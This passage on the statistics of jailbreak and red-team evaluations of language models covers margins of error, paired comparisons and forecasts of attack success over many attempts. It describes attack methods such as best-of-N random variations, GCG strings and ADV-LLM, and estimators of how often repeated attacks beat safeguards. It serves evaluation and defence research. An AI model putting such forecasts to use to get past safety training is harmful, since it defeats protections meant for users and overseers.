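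A few runs are enough for a rough estimate of the spread. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models attempt 99 programming problems five times under each of two prompt templates. Using two or three runs on half the problems, they predicted $\rho$ on the other half with an average error of about 0.1, hardly worse than with all five runs.

Running each problem more times did little to make the average score more precise. About 80% of the problems had the same result, pass or fail, in all five runs, and the median $\rho$ was 0.74. Even unlimited re-runs would have narrowed the median model's interval by only 14%, and the most variable model's by 23%. But Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, so $\rho$ could be lower in jailbreak tests at temperature 1.

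The share of prompts that always get the same verdict is a poor estimate of $\rho$, because it can be high even when $\rho$ is zero. If every prompt had a success probability of 5%, $\rho$ would be zero, but 77% of prompts would still get five refusals in a row. In Larsen's data at temperature 1, the share with the same verdict over five runs was 76% to 87%, depending on the model. Differences between kinds of requests are better evidence that success probabilities vary between prompts. Larsen found that copyright requests got full compliance 45.9% of the time, the highest rate among 12 categories.

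Re-runs also make sense when good prompts are scarce. If a new prompt costs $c_p$ and an attempt costs $c_g$, the number of runs per prompt that gives the most precise average for the money is

$$n^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_g}}$$

If paying an expert to write a prompt costs as much as 100 runs, the best number of runs per prompt is 10 when $\rho$ is 0.5 and about 6 when it is 0.74. The exact choice matters little. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if problems cost ten times more than a tester assumed, using five runs instead of the ideal 16 widens the interval by only 1.3%.

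Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove randomness instead of re-running prompts. Lowering it changes the success probabilities and can turn variation within prompts into variation between them, which re-runs can't reduce. In a simplified case where the first token decides the outcome, greedy decoding turns every success probability below 50% into zero. A set of prompts that each work 5% of the time would then have a measured success rate of zero.

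### The margin for 61 prompts run ten times

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a test with 61 malicious coding requests, such as writing malware. The model ran as an agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, without the extra safeguards that may apply in the released product. Anthropic ran each prompt ten times and reports that the model refused 90.3% of the time, which is 551 refusals in 610 attempts. The table gives no margin of error.

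If the 610 attempts were independent trials with the same success probability, the margin would be ±2.3 points. If each prompt always gave the same result, ten runs of it would give no more information than one, and the margin would be ±7.4 points. The second case can't be exactly right, because 551 isn't a multiple of ten, so at least one prompt must have had mixed results.

The correct margin of error also depends on whether the claim is about these 61 prompts or about similar prompts in general. For a claim about these 61, the choice of prompts adds no error, so the margin only needs to include the variation between re-runs of the same prompt. A claim about similar prompts must also include the variation between prompts.

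| Intraclass correlation $\rho$ | These 61 prompts | Prompts like them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±2.3 points | ±2.3 points |
| 0.25 | ±2.0 | ±4.2 |
| 0.5 | ±1.7 | ±5.5 |
| 0.75 | ±1.2 | ±6.5 |
| 1 | 0 | ±7.4 |

So ±2.3 is the largest plausible margin for the fixed set and the smallest for the wider population. A claim about how Mythos 5.1 handles malicious coding requests in general needs a margin from the last column, but we can't tell from the published average which row applies. The margins in that column are also valid only if the 61 prompts resemble a random sample of such requests. If their writers favoured certain kinds of attack, no margin in the table covers the resulting error.

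These margins use the normal approximation, which Bowyer and colleagues warn against for small tests. In the extreme case where each prompt counts once, six failures in 61 give a Wilson interval of about 80% to 95% for the refusal rate, while the simple ±7.4-point margin has a lower end of 83%.

### Clustered errors and hierarchical models

To calculate the margin properly, a tester needs the results for each prompt. Clustered standard errors treat the runs of one prompt as a group whose results may be related. When every prompt has the same number of runs, the clustered standard error is the standard deviation of the prompts' success rates divided by $\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of prompts.

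Take the earlier example of four prompts that succeeded 10, 5, 1 and 0 times in ten runs, for an average of 40%. Pooling all 40 attempts gives a standard error of 7.7 points. The four rates have a standard deviation of 45 points, so the clustered standard error is 23 points, three times as large. (Four prompts are far too few for a reliable interval, but the direction is right.) For a claim about just these four prompts, the standard error is

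$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)}{n-1}}$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the observed success rate of prompt $i$. This gives 4.9 points. The pooled figure is therefore too small for one purpose and too large for the other. Zhou and colleagues found the same on their programming problems, where the pooled interval was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and twice as wide as necessary for the ones they used.

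Different prompts can form clusters too. A jailbreak test often puts many goals into the same template or tries one goal in several wordings, and such prompts tend to succeed or fail together. In Miller's example of a maths test that contains each of its 250 questions in ten languages, the clustered standard error was almost twice the ordinary one. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, it was three times the ordinary one. Even a weak correlation matters when clusters are big. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that 25 prompts per template with a correlation of 0.1 give a design effect of 3.4, so 500 prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent ones.

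Kaur also shows how a report can leave the unit of analysis unclear. For its Claude 2 model card, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts (1.2%) had produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses could have been harmful, so the rate per response is between 0.24% and 1.2%.

A hierarchical model estimates each prompt's success probability together with the distribution that these probabilities come from, so the other prompts' results serve as a prior. Suppose the full results suggest that success probabilities follow a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9, which has an average of 10%. A prompt that succeeded three times in five runs then gets an estimate of $(1+3)/(10+5)$, or 27%, instead of 60%. One that never succeeded in five runs gets 7% instead of zero. This pull towards the average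 is called shrinkage. It is weaker when a prompt has more runs and stronger when prompts differ less. If 100 prompts all had a true success probability of 10%, the model would usually estimate little spread between them and pull even the highest observed rate most of the way back to 10%.

NIST recommends considering a common hierarchical model called a generalized linear mixed model. It adds a separate effect for each question to the log-odds of success, $\ln[p/(1-p)]$, and usually assumes these effects follow a bell curve. When NIST tried it on results from 22 language models on three ordinary benchmarks, the estimates for the wider population of questions were similar to those from simpler methods, with narrower intervals. The extra precision depends on the mixed model's assumptions, and a bell curve fits badly if most jailbreak prompts never work and a few almost always do. Clustered standard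 errors are safer for a routine average. Hierarchical models are more useful for estimating the success rates of individual prompts and the spread between them.

### Is the difference real?

Testers usually want to compare rates, for example between two models or before and after a fix. The two rates must measure the same thing, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that they often don't. The difference must also be larger than chance would easily produce.

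Say a prompt succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, the developer changes the model, and the prompt then fails in all 10 new runs. Fisher's exact test calculates how often a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur if the change had made no difference. In that case, the three successes would be equally likely to fall on any three of the 20 runs, which gives 1,140 possibilities. In 120 of them, all three are in the first ten runs, and in another 120 they are all in the last ten. The two-sided p-value is therefore 240/1,140, or 0.21, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

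A p-value of 0.21 doesn't show that the fix failed. With ten runs before the fix and ten after, and no successes after it, the tester would need at least five successes before it to reach significance. Even if the fix cut the success probability from 30% to zero, the tester would see five or more only 15% of the time. This chance of detecting a real difference is called the test's power. With 21 runs on each side, the power would be 80%, a common target.

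Smaller differences take far more runs. For success probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the approximate number needed on each side for 80% power is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Telling a 10% success rate from a 5% one takes about 430 independent runs per side. These can be runs of one prompt, if the claim is only about that prompt, or single runs of many prompts. If the tester instead runs fewer prompts ten times each and $\rho$ is 0.5, an unpaired comparison for similar prompts needs 5.5 times as many runs, or about 2,400 per side.

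Kaur calculated the power of public test sets to detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. AdvBench's 520 prompts give a power of 23%, and HarmBench's 400 give 19%, so a developer who halves an already low rate will usually get a result that isn't significant with these sets. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,700 prompts per model with a one-sided test and 4,670 with a two-sided one. Kaur assumed one independent trial per prompt and didn't pair the results.

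### Use the same prompts for both models

A paired comparison sends the same prompts to both models and looks at the difference on each prompt. This removes the luck of giving one model easier prompts. With $n$ runs per prompt on each model, the variance of the average difference is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_d^2 + \frac{\sigma_{w,A}^2+\sigma_{w,B}^2}{n}\right)$$

where $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance of the difference between the two success probabilities across prompts. If the same prompts tend to work on both models, $\sigma_d^2$ is small, and most of the remaining error comes from the random draws.

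Re-runs are more valuable for comparing two models than for estimating one model's average. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on ordinary benchmarks and found that the sampling error in paired differences was typically larger than the error from the choice of questions. On a programming test with 164 questions, an unpaired comparison with one answer per question needs a difference of about 11 points to reach significance. Either pairing or averaging over many answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that re-runs barely help, because they were estimating the score of one model, where most of the error comes from differences between problems.

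In Miller's worked example with 198 questions, going from one to ten answers per question lowers the smallest difference that a paired test can detect with 80% power from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The example uses 1/9 for $\sigma_d^2$, but Miller's assumptions imply 1/12. The corrected figures are 12.9 and 6.8 points, which lead to the same conclusion.

Pairing helps more when some prompts work much more often than others. Suppose that 10% of prompts always work, the rest never do, and a fix blocks half of the ones that work. With one run per model, the tester can look only at prompts whose verdict changed. If the fix had no effect, changes in each direction would be equally likely, so six changes from success to failure and none in the other direction would give a p-value of $2\times(1/2)^6$, or 0.03. About 160 prompts give 80% power, compared with 430 per model without pairing. But if every prompt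 worked 10% of the time before the fix and 5% after, pairing would gain nothing, because all prompts would be equally likely to work.

Anthropic's coding test shows why the results for each prompt matter. On the same 61 prompts, Claude Opus 5 refused in 510 of 610 runs (83.6%) and Mythos 5.1 in 551 (90.3%), a difference of 6.7 points. If the runs are independent, the margin on that difference is at most ±3.8 points for these prompts, so Mythos 5.1 refuses them more often. If the aim is to generalize to similar prompts, an unpaired margin could be as wide as ±11.9 points. Pairing the results by prompt would probably narrow it, but perhaps not enough to rule out no difference. For example, if each prompt gave the same result every time, and Opus 5 failed on the same prompts as Mythos 5.1 plus four others, a paired test would give a p-value of 0.125.

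Claude Sonnet 5 and the older Mythos 5 tie for the top score in that table, 90.7%. That's two more refusals than Mythos 5.1 had in 610 attempts. Anthropic puts the best score in bold and notes that the bolding ignores the margin of error.

### Testing many differences at once

At a 5% significance level, a comparison between two models with no real difference gives a false alarm one time in twenty on average. If a tester makes 20 independent comparisons and none of the differences are real, the chance that at least one looks significant is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Comparing every pair of models in a group of seven takes 21 comparisons.

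*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models in this way, with 250 results for each, and reported significant differences for 14 of the 21 pairs without correcting for multiple comparisons. If all seven models were equally vulnerable, we would expect about one pair to differ significantly by chance. At least some of the differences are therefore almost certainly real, but a reader can't assume that all 14 are.

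The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. At a level of 0.05, 21 comparisons require each p-value to be below 0.0024. Mistral-7B's differences from Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B both pass, with p-values below 0.001. Holm's method gives the same protection but is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/21, the next with 0.05/20 and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. Someone screening hundreds of prompts who can accept a few false alarms may prefer the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of discoveries that are false.

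Hierarchical models are another way to handle many comparisons, because shrinkage pulls the extreme results most likely to be lucky toward the average. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) uses one instead of a separate pass mark for each category. To check whether stopping tests early had changed their results, *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) paired scores from the full and shortened tests item by item, then used a hierarchical model to pool the differences across test conditions.

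Whichever method testers use, they should count every comparison they make, including the ones they don't report. A tester who tries 20 versions of a fix and publishes only the one with a p-value of 0.04 has very weak evidence that it works.

### Re-testing only the prompts that worked

A developer who finds a set of working jailbreaks will naturally test a fix on those prompts first. This makes almost any fix look good, including one that does nothing.

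Suppose that each of 1,000 prompts has a 5% probability of success. On a single run, about 50 succeed. If the developer runs those 50 again without changing anything, only two or three succeed, so the success rate seems to have fallen from 100% to 5%. But each prompt's probability of success was 5% on both runs, and the 50 were selected because they had succeeded by luck on the first.

For prompts that succeeded on the first run, the expected success rate on the second is $\mu+\rho(1-\mu)$. With an average success probability of 5%, this is 5% when $\rho$ is 0, 52.5% when it is 0.5, and 100% when it is 1. So even with large differences between prompts, nearly half of the jailbreaks can seem to disappear without any fix. This doesn't happen only if every prompt always gives the same result.

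Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Guessing Without Momentum*, measured the same effect in a model playing unfamiliar puzzle games. They took four games in which the model had failed a level, restored each to an earlier point, and let the model continue ten times with a hint and ten times without. Without the hint, it completed the level in 19 of 40 attempts. At three of the four points, it succeeded 14 times in 30 both with and without the hint. If they had run only the attempts with the hint, it would have appeared to produce all 14 successes. At the fourth point, where the researchers had first noticed the problem that the hint addresses, the model succeeded 17 times in 20 with the hint and 9 times in 20 without, over two rounds of testing.

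A developer can avoid this problem by running the selected prompts again on both the old and the new model, and excluding the runs used for selection from the comparison. If the old model won't be available after the change, the developer has to do its extra runs beforehand. The result then applies only to the selected prompts.

Re-testing the whole set also catches successes from prompts that failed the first time. In the example with 1,000 prompts and no real change, the second test would again produce about 50 successes, 47 or 48 of them from such prompts. Re-testing the whole set would also show whether a real fix had made some other prompts more effective. If the developer trained the new model on the prompts that worked, the comparison also needs new prompts, because the model may have learned to refuse little beyond those particular wordings.

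## Estimating success within many attempts from few

A tester who has run each prompt 20 times can estimate directly from the results how often an attacker with 5 attempts would succeed. For an attacker with 1,000 attempts, the tester has to extrapolate, and the forecast depends on how many prompts succeed too rarely to show up in 20 runs. A single response is the weakest basis for an estimate. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer et al., 2025) found that testing one greedy output overstates how robust a model is.

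### Up to the number of runs made

Suppose a prompt succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs, and the attacker gets $k$ attempts, where $k$ is no larger than $n$. Picking $k$ of the runs at random imitates one such attacker. The share of all possible picks that include at least one success is

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI proposed this estimator in 2021 for tests of programming ability, where researchers call the rate pass@k. If 2 of 20 runs succeed, then 8,568 of the 15,504 ways to pick 5 runs (55.3%) contain no success. The estimated chance that an attacker succeeds within 5 attempts is therefore 44.7%.

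Putting the observed rate of 10% into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives 41.0% instead. This plug-in method gives estimates that are too low on average. If $p$ is 10%, the true chance is 41.0%, but the plug-in estimates from many 20-run tests average only 37.8%. The observed rate varies from test to test and, by Jensen's inequality, that variation lowers the average. Chen's estimates average exactly the true chance, because any five runs all fail with probability $(1-p)^5$, and averaging over every group of five doesn't change that. ASR@k is again the average over all goals.

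An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise, especially when $k$ is close to $n$. When they are equal, the estimate for each goal is either 0 or 1. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, a July 2026 study of jailbreak defences, Zhang, Liu and colleagues made 100 attempts at each of 100 goals on Gemma 2 9B, then repeated the test on different hardware. The share of attempts that succeeded barely changed, from 0.22% to 0.20%, but ASR@100 fell from 15% to 8%. With only about 20 successes in 10,000 attempts, the number of goals that had at least one success was largely a matter of luck.

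Bootstrap intervals for these estimates can be badly wrong. Resampling the runs within each goal can remove a goal's only success, but it can't add a success to a goal that had none, so the resampled rates are too low. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues with a true ASR@100 of 63.4%, the 95% bootstrap interval contained that value in only 4% of the simulated tests. Resampling whole goals and leaving each goal's runs unchanged avoids this particular bias.

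They also found that some of their sets of 100 attempts each amounted to a single attempt, although every response looked normal on its own, because they had repeated an unchanged prompt at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. They now divide the number of distinct responses to each goal by the number of attempts. After they raised the temperature to 1, this ratio was 0.97 to 1.00 in their main tests. A low ratio doesn't always indicate an error, since a filter that blocks a prompt may return the same refusal every time.

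### Why the observed rates can't predict 1,000 attempts

Chen's estimator doesn't work when $k$ is larger than $n$, and putting each prompt's observed rate into $1-(1-p)^k$ instead is very inaccurate for large $k$. A prompt with a $p$ of 0.5% has no successes in 100 runs 61% of the time, and the forecast is then 0% for any number of attempts. The other 39% of the time, the observed rate is at least 1%, and the forecast for 1,000 attempts is above 99.99%. The average forecast for 1,000 attempts is therefore about 39%, but the prompt's actual chance of succeeding at least once in that many attempts is 99%.

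For a set of goals, the plug-in forecast of ASR@1000 from 100 runs is almost equal to ASR@100, because it treats every goal with at least one success as almost certain to succeed and every other goal as impossible. Using it is equivalent to assuming that the attacker's last 900 attempts will not succeed on any new goals.

A better forecast has to say something about the goals with very low success probabilities. After $k$ attempts, most goals with a $p$ well above $1/k$ have succeeded and most with a $p$ well below it haven't. The share of goals that survive 1,000 attempts is therefore roughly the share with a $p$ below 0.1%. A hundred runs can't measure so low a probability for any single goal. But the numbers of goals with no successes, one, two and so on give some idea of how the probabilities are spread, and a tester can assume that the pattern continues below the range the test could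 measure. (Jones and colleagues made a similar assumption at the other end of the range, to predict the most effective of many prompts.)

### A power law for repeated attempts

Hughes, Price and colleagues published the first widely used forecasts in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (December 2024). Their attack sends random variations of a request, for example with changed capital letters, until one works or the attempts run out. The variations don't depend on earlier responses, so $1-(1-p)^k$ still applies to each goal if $p$ is the average success probability over all variations.

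They tried 159 HarmBench goals on several commercial and open models, with up to 10,000 variations of each text request and 7,200 for images and audio. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the plain text requests succeeded 0.6% of the time on one attempt. With variations, 41% of the goals succeeded within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. When Hughes and colleagues plotted $-\ln(\text{ASR@}k)$ against $k$ with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fell close to a straight line for most models. This is a power law:

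$$-\ln(\text{ASR@}k) = a\,k^{-b}$$

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $-\ln(0.41)$ is 0.89 and $-\ln(0.78)$ is 0.25, so each tenfold increase in attempts divided the negative log of the success rate by about 1.9. If that trend continued, 100,000 attempts would succeed on 88% of the goals.

Fitting the line to the first 1,000 attempts and using it to predict the final rate gave an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio, or 4.6 over all models and types of input. The forecasts were consistently too low for models with high final success rates. Some curves also flattened artificially because the attack stops at the first response that the automatic judge accepts. If a person later rejects that response, the goal counts as a failure even though the remaining attempts were never made.

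The power law was at first only an observed pattern. It was slightly puzzling because the chance of failing all $k$ attempts at a single goal is $(1-p)^k$, which shrinks exponentially, far faster than any power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* traced the pattern to differences in success probability between goals. The easy goals succeed early, and those that remain have success probabilities closer and closer to zero.

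A straight line fitted to the early part of the curve may therefore reflect only the easier goals, as Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. Suppose the share of goals still unbroken after $k$ attempts is $0.9/k + 0.1/k^{0.1}$. It falls from 100% after one attempt to 17% after ten, and a straight line through those two points on log-log axes predicts 0.5% after 1,000. The true figure is 5%, because by then the first term is close to zero and the second, which shrinks much more slowly, makes up nearly all of the total. Ordinary regression also treats the points on the curve as independent and equally precise, when they all come from the same runs and some are much noisier than others.

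### SABER: fitting the spread between goals

Kazdan and colleagues proposed directly estimating how success probabilities vary across goals. In January 2026, Feng, Liu and colleagues presented a similar approach for jailbreaks, called SABER, in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. SABER assumes that the goals' success probabilities $p$ follow a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The average success probability is then $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and a small $\alpha$ means that many goals have a $p$ close to zero.

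The tester first makes $n$ attempts at each goal and counts the successes. If the assumption is right, the chance that a goal has $c$ successes is

$$P(c)=\binom{n}{c}\frac{B(c+\alpha,\;n-c+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where $B$ is the beta function, a standard function that most statistics software includes. This is the beta-binomial distribution, which combines the spread between goals with the luck of the individual runs. A computer searches for the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed counts most likely. Fitting a Beta curve to the observed rates $c/n$ would be simpler, but it would treat a goal with no successes in 100 runs as if its $p$ were exactly zero. The beta-binomial fit allows for the possibility that its $p$ is 0.5% or 1%.

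The share of goals that survive $k$ attempts is the average of $(1-p)^k$ over the fitted distribution. For large $k$ this simplifies to

$$1-\text{ASR@}k \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The first factor is a constant, so $\alpha$ alone determines how fast the remaining goals fall. With an $\alpha$ of 1, ten times as many attempts leave a tenth as many goals unbroken. With an $\alpha$ of 0.16, they leave 69% as many.

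The tester already has a measured ASR@n, so Feng and colleagues use it to replace the constant:

$$\text{ASR@}k \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{k}\right)^{\alpha}$$

They call this the anchored estimator. In one of their tests, about 63.4% of the goals succeeded within 100 attempts, 36.6% did not, and the fitted $\alpha$ was 0.16. To forecast the result for 1,000 attempts, the formula multiplies 36.6% by $0.1^{0.16}$, or 0.69. That leaves 25.3% of the goals without a success, so the forecast success rate is 74.7%. The measured rate was 75.2%.

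The full experiment used 159 HarmBench goals and all 12 combinations of three attacks, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini) and two automatic judges. Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts at each goal to establish the true rates, then gave the estimator a random 100 of them. Its forecasts of ASR@1000 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the plug-in method. The estimator's largest average error was 6.05 points, when it predicted 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%.

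The plug-in method is a weak baseline because it can barely forecast any growth beyond ASR@100. In one of the 12 combinations, every goal had already succeeded within 100 attempts, so there was no further growth to predict. Still, an average error of 1.66 points is small. When Feng and colleagues cut the runs per goal from 200 to 50, the average error for ASR@1000 rose only from 1.3 to 2.3 points.

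They also tried different ways of splitting a fixed number of attempts between goals and runs per goal. With about 8,000 attempts, 159 goals with 50 runs each gave an average error of 2.15 points, and 40 goals with 200 runs each gave 2.27. With about 800 attempts, 80 goals with ten runs each had the lowest error of the three designs they tried, 2.98 points. So a forecast doesn't need very many runs per goal, and the exact number doesn't matter much.

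Kazdan and colleagues instead send each new attempt to one of the goals that seem hardest so far. Unequal numbers of attempts distort a directly measured ASR@k, but the beta-binomial fit can handle them because it accounts for how many attempts each goal received. In simulations, their method did at least about as well as giving every goal the same number of attempts, and much better when a few very hard goals were mixed with many easy ones. They couldn't isolate the method's benefit on real data.

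SABER can also give a confidence interval, but the simple version for the anchored formula accounts only for uncertainty in $\alpha$, not for error in the measured ASR@n or the possibility that the success probabilities don't follow a Beta distribution. The fitted $\alpha$ applies only to the goals, attack, model and judge tested.

### Rankings that reverse with more attempts

Two attacks can have different values of $\alpha$, so the one that does better on a single attempt may fall behind over more attempts. In Feng and colleagues' tests on GPT-4.1 mini, ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text that makes a request more likely to succeed, did better than random text changes with one attempt but worse with 15. The fitted parameters explain this reversal, and the middle columns of this table give the success rates they imply.

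| Attack | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@1000 | Measured ASR@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 0.16 | 0.44 | 27% | 49% | 65% | 76% | 75% |
| Random text changes | 0.37 | 2.14 | 15% | 50% | 77% | 90% | 93% |

ADV-LLM works very well on some goals and hardly ever on others, so repeating it adds little. Random text changes have a modest chance of success on many more goals.

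The same thing happens with defences. Zhang and colleagues tested two on Gemma 2 9B. Attempts succeeded 0.2% of the time against the first and 4.4% against the second, so the first is about 20 times better by single attempts. But with 100 attempts per goal, the attacker achieved 12 of the 100 goals against the first and 10 against the second, a difference too small to rank them. On Llama 3.1 8B, a third defence cut the share of successful attempts from 50% to 33% but lowered ASR@100 only from 95% to 93%.

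Feng and colleagues suggest reporting how many attempts an attack needs to reach a given success rate. Using 200 runs per goal, they predicted that three combinations would reach 95% after 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These predictions extend to at most about two and a half times the number of runs, and predictions further out can be extremely sensitive to small changes in $\alpha$. For the attacks in the table, the anchored formula predicts that random text changes reach 95% after about 6,000 attempts and ADV-LLM after about 25 million. If ADV-LLM's $\alpha$ were 0.15 instead of 0.16, the formula would predict 58 million.

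### Goals that may never succeed

Under a Beta distribution, every goal has some chance of success, so ASR@k approaches 100% as $k$ grows. But some goals may never succeed, for example because a filter blocks every version of the request. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share $\pi$ of the goals has a success probability of exactly zero and the rest follow a Beta distribution. ASR@k then levels off at $1-\pi$.

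If 40 of 100 goals never succeed in 100 attempts, all 40 may be impossible, or most of them may succeed within 10,000 attempts. Both explanations can fit the observed counts about equally well, but they lead to very different forecasts.

Zhang and colleagues faced this problem when predicting the results of more than 100 attempts against a defence that makes the model assess each request before answering. On their three main models, no attempt had succeeded for 33, 78 and 85 of the 100 goals, so they fitted a Beta distribution with an added share of goals for which no attempt could succeed.

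| Model | Measured ASR@100 | Fitted ASR@100 | Forecast ASR@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22% | 18.9% | 21.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15% | 9.3% | 14.4% |

Zhang and colleagues forecast lower success rates within 1,000 attempts than they had already measured within 100. This is impossible, because any success within the first 100 attempts also counts as a success within 1,000. They attribute the error to using a single Beta distribution, which couldn't represent both the goals where nearly every attempt succeeded and those where attempts rarely did. They drew no conclusions about larger numbers of attempts.

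This is a fair warning about the Beta assumption but a weak test of SABER. Zhang and colleagues fitted their curve by the method of moments, which matches summary figures such as the average and the variance. The easy goals largely determine those figures, but the forecast depends on the hard ones. SABER's beta-binomial fit instead uses the full set of counts, and its anchored formula starts from the measured ASR@100, so it can't predict a lower rate for more than 100 attempts.

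But Feng and colleagues' own checks point to the same weakness. The Beta assumption passed their statistical tests in 9 of the 12 combinations. In the other three, the fit was borderline or too many goals had observed rates near 0 or 1. The forecasts for those three were still fairly accurate, with average errors of 0.5, 2.3 and 6.05 points.

### Does the power law hold?

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, September 2026) argues that there is no fixed power law. It borrows a model from the physics of glass, in which particles escape from traps of different depths. Each goal has a barrier $E$, and its success probability is about $e^{-E}$. The barriers follow a bell curve across goals, so the success probabilities are log-normal rather than Beta-distributed. For Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, the fitted barriers have a mean of 4.40 and a standard deviation of 1.76, so a typical goal succeeds on 1.2% of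 attempts, and about one in 44 goals succeeds on fewer than 0.04%.

A bell curve has few extreme values, so the trap model contains fewer nearly impossible goals than a Beta distribution does. As a result, each tenfold increase in attempts divides the share of unbroken goals by a growing factor, whereas with a Beta distribution the factor eventually settles at $10^\alpha$. Biroli measured the exponent corresponding to $\alpha$, which rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off.

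Biroli then compared the trap model with SABER's Beta distribution on 400 AdvBench prompts and two Qwen models. Both used data from 100 random variations of each prompt to predict the share of prompts for which none of 10,000 variations would jailbreak the model. The trap model's forecast was off by a factor of about 1.2 on both models. The Beta forecast was off by a factor of about 1.7 on the smaller model and 2 on the larger one. The trap model was also more accurate with a stricter judge and on prompts left out of the fit.

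On the smaller model, however, the two forecasts were equally good up to about 300 attempts, and by then fewer than one prompt in 1,000 should have not yet been jailbroken. An error by a factor of 1.7 in so small a share changes the success rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The trap model's forecast also needed a lot of data. To predict 10,000 attempts, Biroli fitted it to 300 responses for each of 100 variations, or 30,000 responses per prompt. Most of the experiments added random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the language model, which an outside attacker can't do, though Biroli reports that the trap model's structure also holds for the character changes that Hughes and colleagues used.

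The older results suggest that Biroli may be right. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low for models with high final success rates, and Feng and colleagues' forecasts were also too low more often than too high. If the exponent rises with the number of attempts, a forecast that holds it fixed will tend to be too low.

### When growth turns exponential

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, propose a different exception to the power law. Suppose an attack is so strong that even the hardest goal has some minimum chance of success. The share of unbroken goals then follows

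$$1-\text{ASR@}k \approx C\,k^{-\nu}e^{-\mu k}$$

where $C$ is a constant, $\nu$ is the power-law exponent and $e^{-\mu}$ is the highest chance of failure that any goal can have. If some goals are almost perfectly safe, $\mu$ is zero and only the power law remains. If every goal has at least a 1% chance of success, $\mu$ is about 0.01. The exponential factor is then 0.90 after ten attempts, 0.37 after 100 and 0.00005 after 1,000. A short test would hardly notice it, but it would decide the outcome of a long attack.

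Halder and colleagues found approximately straight lines when they sent plain requests repeatedly. When they added strings from the GCG attack, the curve for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct bent sharply, while the curve for a stronger OpenAI model stayed close to straight. They conclude that growth becomes exponential when the attack is strong relative to the model's safety training.

Biroli's simpler explanation is that every finite test set has a hardest goal. Once all the others have succeeded, the remaining failure rate comes only from that goal's $(1-p)^k$, which shrinks exponentially even if harder goals exist outside the test set. In Biroli's data, random subsets of the prompts followed the trap model's curve for a while and then became exponential, later for larger subsets. A limited test set should produce this pattern, but the result doesn't rule out a true minimum in Halder and colleagues'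 experiments, which used different attacks.

### Where the forecasts differ

Suppose a test gives an ASR@10 of 50% and an ASR@100 of 75%. Each account can match both numbers. The table extends each account to more attempts, using the formulas for large $k$. The last two rows also use illustrative values for the share of impossible goals and the minimum success probability.

| Account | ASR@1000 | ASR@10,000 |
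|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues' power law | 89% | 95% |
| Beta distribution (SABER) | 88% | 94% |
| Log-normal distribution (trap model) | 91% | 98% |
| One goal in five never succeeds | 79% | 80% |
| Every goal succeeds at least 0.3% of the time | 99% | over 99.99% |

The first three forecasts are within 3 points of each other at 1,000 attempts, so the argument over power laws matters little for a tenfold extrapolation. The forecast depends much more on whether some goals are impossible, or none are even very hard. A tester with 100 runs per goal can reasonably use SABER to forecast ASR@1000, but should say that the true rate may well be higher. For 10,000 attempts, it would be more honest to report a range from several models than a single number.

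More attempts at the goals that have never been achieved would help test whether they are impossible. In Biroli's data, up to 43 of the 400 prompts never succeeded under the stricter judging. Even 10,000 failures in a row only put an upper bound of 0.03% on a goal's success probability. But if hardly any of those prompts succeeded within 100,000 attempts, a statistical model that includes impossible goals would be much more plausible than a Beta or log-normal one.

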